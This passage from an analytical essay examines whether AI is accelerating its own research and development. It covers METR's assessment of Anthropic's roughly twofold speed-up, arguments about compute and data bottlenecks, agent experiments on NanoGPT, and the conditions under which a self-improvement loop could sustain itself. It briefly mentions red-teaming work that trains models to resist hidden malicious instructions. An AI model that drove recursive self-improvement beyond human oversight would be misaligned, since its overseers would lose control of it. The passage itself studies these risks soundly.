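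Gundlach and colleagues attribute all but a factor of about 6.5 of the estimated 22,000-fold gain to changes in model design and training, which seems to leave little room for better data. But they were trying to explain gains in the loss, which may miss most of what better data does. Carefully chosen text can make a model much better at mathematics without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages. Gundlach's more recent figure of 1.6-fold a year with data held fixed is easier to reconcile with Millidge. If pretraining improves threefold a year in total, a factor of 1.9 remains for better data and larger scale together.

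For an automated laboratory, where better data comes from matters more than how much it contributed to past progress. Software can filter web text, and a model can write mathematics problems and keep those whose answers pass a check. AI systems could do this work without human help, so these gains belong to the returns to research. The work still requires compute, and Transformer cites guesses that laboratories use around 20 percent of theirs to generate data. Gains from filtering are also limited, because once a collection contains only the best text, there is nothing left to remove.

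Data from human experts is different. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for training frontier models, told Transformer that too few people have the skills his work requires. To teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, for example, he needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many top red teamers in the world". If past progress relied on a growing supply of such experts, their work is another outside input that was not constant in any of the datasets, and estimates of r attribute its contribution to software researchers.

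Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, argues that much of what AI research requires, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, exists only in people's heads. Recording it would take repeated attempts, which he thinks would stretch an intelligence explosion out by several years. Davidson replies that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI needs, which means much better learning methods must be possible, and that companies will pay to remove any shortage of data.

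Spending gives some support to Davidson's view. AI companies pay billions of dollars a year for outside data, compared with tens of billions for compute. If an input's effect is estimated from its share of the budget, as Ho and Whitfill do for compute, one percent more expert data would raise research effort by only a small fraction of a percent. But budget share understates the importance of an input that is cheap and has no substitute, and nobody has measured how well AI could do without expert data.

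### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effects of data and algorithms by training models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new datasets, at several scales. If the advantage of the new algorithms grew with model size, small experiments such as Patel and Han's would have understated it. Researchers would also need to score the models on both loss and practical tasks, because the estimated contribution of data can differ greatly between the two.

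Separating the effects of labour and compute requires changing one while the other stays fixed, which has never happened. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, much like the trials that Whitfill and Wu plan. AI agents also make a more direct test of r possible. A laboratory could have a growing team of agents work on one training problem, with a fixed number of chips for their experiments. Once the team's efforts were growing steadily, a tenfold increase in its size would make training about 16 times as efficient if r is 1.2 but only about twice as efficient if r is 0.32, a difference that even a noisy experiment could detect.

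The agents would have to run on separate chips, so that adding agents didn't take compute away from the experiments. The test would measure only the value of having more agents. To measure the value of smarter ones, the laboratory could repeat the test with successive generations of models and compare how much research each produced with the same compute.

Ho and Whitfill suggest two checks that don't require new experiments. If the important improvements came mostly from the laboratories with the most compute, compute was probably a strong constraint. If the same few people kept producing them wherever they worked, talent probably mattered more. These explanations can be hard to separate because talented people tend to join the companies with the most chips.

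Extrapolating from any such test to a fully automated laboratory would still be risky. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested growth models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. An automated laboratory might multiply its research labour a thousandfold within a few years, and an r that held steady over a tenfold increase could fall long before labour had grown that much.

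## What AI-assisted research has shown so far

The historical estimates of r come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough of it at the leading laboratories that one could look for an effect on the pace of progress. The most direct evidence that research can speed up without faster growth in training compute comes from Anthropic.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026, after its staff had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 people and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and data on which staff had contributed to which advances. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

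METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because it expected diminishing returns. It also knew that progress relied on growing compute, so other inputs would probably have had to grow remarkably to cause such an acceleration. Someone who takes scaling laws as a measure of how hard AI is to improve would expect roughly the same.

METR nevertheless found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering its other evidence as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

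METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If compute kept growing at its old rate and adding points at the old rate, the rest of the process must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. For example, if compute growth accounted for half of the earlier gains, everything else must now add points 2.8 times as fast as before (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9). Across the confidence interval, that multiple ranges from 2 to 4.6.

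A laboratory can apparently work much faster without moving faster along the scaling curve, but this was not a test of how much progress it could make with a fixed supply of chips.

### How solid the twofold figure is

The estimate depends heavily on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative choices of analysis. When METR included models from every developer, the estimated acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

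Including unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the company hadn't released. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The public can't test these models, so outsiders would have had difficulty finding the same acceleration.

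The earlier rate might also have been unusually low. METR lists this among the reasons it could be overestimating the change, along with causes other than AI and the index's focus on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Before METR's study, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have caught up when it released Claude Mythos Preview. He also suggested that it might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much as its predecessor. METR rejects the compute explanation, and its access to internal records makes this more credible than an inference from prices, but it doesn't rule out catching up.

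Another possibility is that a new training method caused a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Reasoning models had already appeared in 2024, during METR's baseline period, so they are a better explanation for the longer trend than for a change that began in October 2025. Still, a single good idea can raise the rate of progress without any feedback from AI to research.

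Benchmarks are becoming less useful for settling this. Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models answer nearly everything correctly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the research-related abilities of public models have been rising fast and are also getting harder to measure.

METR also had evidence it couldn't publish, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR says the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

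One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it might lose future access to companies if it criticises the redactions.

The redactions don't seem to have hidden a lower internal estimate. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and called a larger speed-up plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section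 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, replied on the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He defended the redactions, saying that revealing what caused the speed-up would help other companies go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

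### AI's share of the credit

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration as of October 2026. It is much less sure of this than of the acceleration itself, and it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The benchmark scores can't show what caused them to rise. METR relied on interviews, internal surveys and evidence it couldn't publish.

The weakest point is that METR's public conclusions rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute, which researchers use to test ideas. A lab could keep enlarging its released models at the usual rate while giving its researchers many more chips.

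Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this. If AI helps researchers produce and code more ideas, they need more compute to test them. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

This is the earlier production function with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If AI doubles researchers' output, progress is twice as fast when experiment compute also doubles, but only 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast when experiment compute stays the same.

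When both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the gain and compute for 45 percent. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent, attributing 44 percent of the acceleration to AI's help to researchers and 36 percent to experiment compute. The remaining 20 percent has other causes. If compute had the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave it at OpenAI, AI's help to researchers would account for only about 26 percent of the acceleration.

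Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, not from spending records. His argument also assumes that the company could get more compute without paying much more for each additional chip. In practice, it would have to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. If the cost of additional compute rose 2.5-fold with every doubling, Anthropic would add much less, and AI would get about 80 percent of the credit it shares with experiment compute.

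METR and Tadepalli could also both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought extra experiment compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI caused the entire gain from the extra research labour and compute, since neither would have been there without it. But if the supply of chips had been fixed, AI would have caused only the smaller part of that gain. The fixed-supply case is the relevant one for a software intelligence explosion on existing hardware.

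METR's view of the coming year has the same limitation. It saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. A company that can keep adding chips could go a year without running short of experiment compute, even if a company with a fixed supply would run short within weeks.

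Some readers still draw strong conclusions from the lack of visible bottlenecks. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a slowdown. But his extrapolation assumes that both compute growth and AI's contribution continue, so it can't show how much progress either would produce without the other.

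### What staff and companies report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than the benchmark scores show. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, on average. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

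METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort, and because a person who finishes tasks faster doesn't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount. Greenblatt had already questioned a smaller figure, a fourfold gain, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, he argues, that gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, without AI and without getting tired. The speedup would cover meetings and thinking as well as writing code. He considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

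Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that this makes researchers more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as before. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. AI often writes longer programs than people do, which would make the gain smaller. Research as a whole would also speed up by less than researchers' productivity rises, because it depends on compute too.

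Greenblatt's formula shows how much less. The table's middle column uses his weight for labour, and the last column uses the weight of one third from Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI.

| Productivity of researchers | Speed of progress with matching compute | Same compute, labour weight 0.55 | Same compute, labour weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |
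| 12 times | 12 times | 3.9 times | 2.3 times |

Even if staff were 12 times as productive, progress would be only two to four times as fast without more experiment compute. One would therefore expect a gap between the polls and the benchmark scores if compute limits research, so the gap doesn't prove that employees are mistaken. METR's doubts about the polls are still justified.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI does. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposes tracking AI's role in research, human oversight of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports the first results. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from almost nothing at the start of the year, and collaborated on about 90 percent.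 More than 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time.

These figures measure AI's share of the work, not the speed of research. If a laboratory gave its agents thousands of small tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, AI's share would rise but progress would hardly change. An AI that led little of the research might still speed it up a great deal by removing a common delay. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, although researchers saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

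### Cheap gains that ran out

An experiment with less human help had more modest results. In July 2026, METR had AI agents try to speed up training in NanoGPT, a small open-source program for training a language model. The agents found some cheap improvements, but their progress levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run.

An apple-picking model would explain both the quick start and the plateau. Possible improvements are like apples hanging at different heights. A better AI can reach higher, and a larger budget lets it search more of the branches within its reach. The first apples are easy to find because plenty are left. Later ones are harder to find, and more searching doesn't help the AI get apples above its reach.

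Suppose every $500 of work finds half of the remaining improvements that the agents are able to find. They will have found half after $500, three quarters after $1,000 and 98 percent after $3,000. Another $3,000 would find less than 2 percent of the total. Someone might therefore predict a long period of rapid progress after seeing only the first $500 of work, or conclude that AI couldn't do research after seeing only the second $3,000.

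A more capable model can find improvements that earlier models couldn't, which could reconcile the NanoGPT result with METR's findings at Anthropic. The company keeps training better models rather than leaving one generation of agents to work on the same small program. Its human researchers also supply new ideas, and it works on many problems at once. The company's overall progress therefore needn't plateau, even if each model plateaus on each problem.

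Whether the harvests could continue without outside help depends on how many new apples each one brings within the next model's reach. Suppose the first harvest yields 100 apples, and each harvest brings 80% as many new ones within reach. The next harvests yield 80, 64 and then 51, and the total never exceeds 500. If each harvest instead brings 120% as many within reach, each is larger than the last. This is the loop condition in another form, and a quick first harvest can happen in either case.

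Each new Claude model has probably become more capable partly because of more training compute, as well as research advances. METR found that training compute didn't grow faster, but its continued growth would still have contributed. We therefore can't tell from the Anthropic data whether the research gains from each new model would keep increasing on fixed hardware.

The NanoGPT result also has limits as evidence against an explosion. Training a small model to a fixed standard is a narrow task, and many of the easy improvements may already have been found. An agent working on a new architecture or a new source of data might have far more to discover. The agents' budget of a few thousand dollars was very small compared with the billions a leading laboratory spends on research, although a larger budget wouldn't have helped much if the agents had run out of ideas.

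A shortage of compute can't easily explain the plateau if more money would have bought more experiments as well as more agent time. The agents seem to have lacked good ideas instead. This fits Naam's doubts about adding more agents of the same ability better than it fits the argument about scarce experiments.

### Longer tasks and more spending at OpenAI

As Naam pointed out, OpenAI's models need human help on surprisingly short research tasks. One likely reason is that real research often lacks the clear instructions and automatic scoring that benchmark tasks usually have. A model may have to work out what a vague request means, notice that an experiment is measuring the wrong thing, or find a fact that a colleague never wrote down.

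Waiting for human correction slows the self-improvement loop. If an agent finishes a six-hour task in 20 minutes but then waits three hours for a person to correct its work, the task still takes more than half as long as before. Faster or cheaper agents can't remove that delay. A small gain in reliability could remove much of it, so progress might jump when models no longer need the correction. A poor record on real tasks is therefore better evidence about the current loop than about next year's.

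Naam's figures for token use at OpenAI also suggest that more AI work doesn't automatically lead to more experiments. If the extra tokens caused all the extra experiments, each doubling of token use raised the number of experiments by only about 7 percent.

That calculation probably doesn't measure the value of the agents. They might have helped people choose better experiments, write better code or analyse results, none of which requires running more experiments. New agents also use many tokens per problem because they reason at length and check their work. But the small rise is consistent with chips, rather than code, limiting the number of experiments. Tadepalli quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that ideas and compute now limit the work and that code no longer does.

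By July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. It can grow 100-fold again only if it is still at or below 1 percent.

The increase shows that OpenAI now thinks coding agents are worth far more of its scarce chips than it did half a year earlier. OpenAI might be overestimating their value if staff use agents freely because nobody charges them for the tokens, or because managers reward heavy use. But chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so the company has a reason to stop the growth if it gets little in return.

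A 100-fold rise in an input doesn't mean a 100-fold rise in research. We can't say how much it strengthens the loop without knowing the input's current share of research spending. In the spending-based calculation from Cunningham and colleagues' model, the loop's strength is about one to two times inference's share of research spending when r is 1. If coding inference now takes 5 percent of that spending, it contributes 0.05 to 0.1. If it takes 50 percent, it contributes 0.5 to 1, which is close to the threshold at which the loop could sustain itself. What OpenAI has published is consistent with either share.
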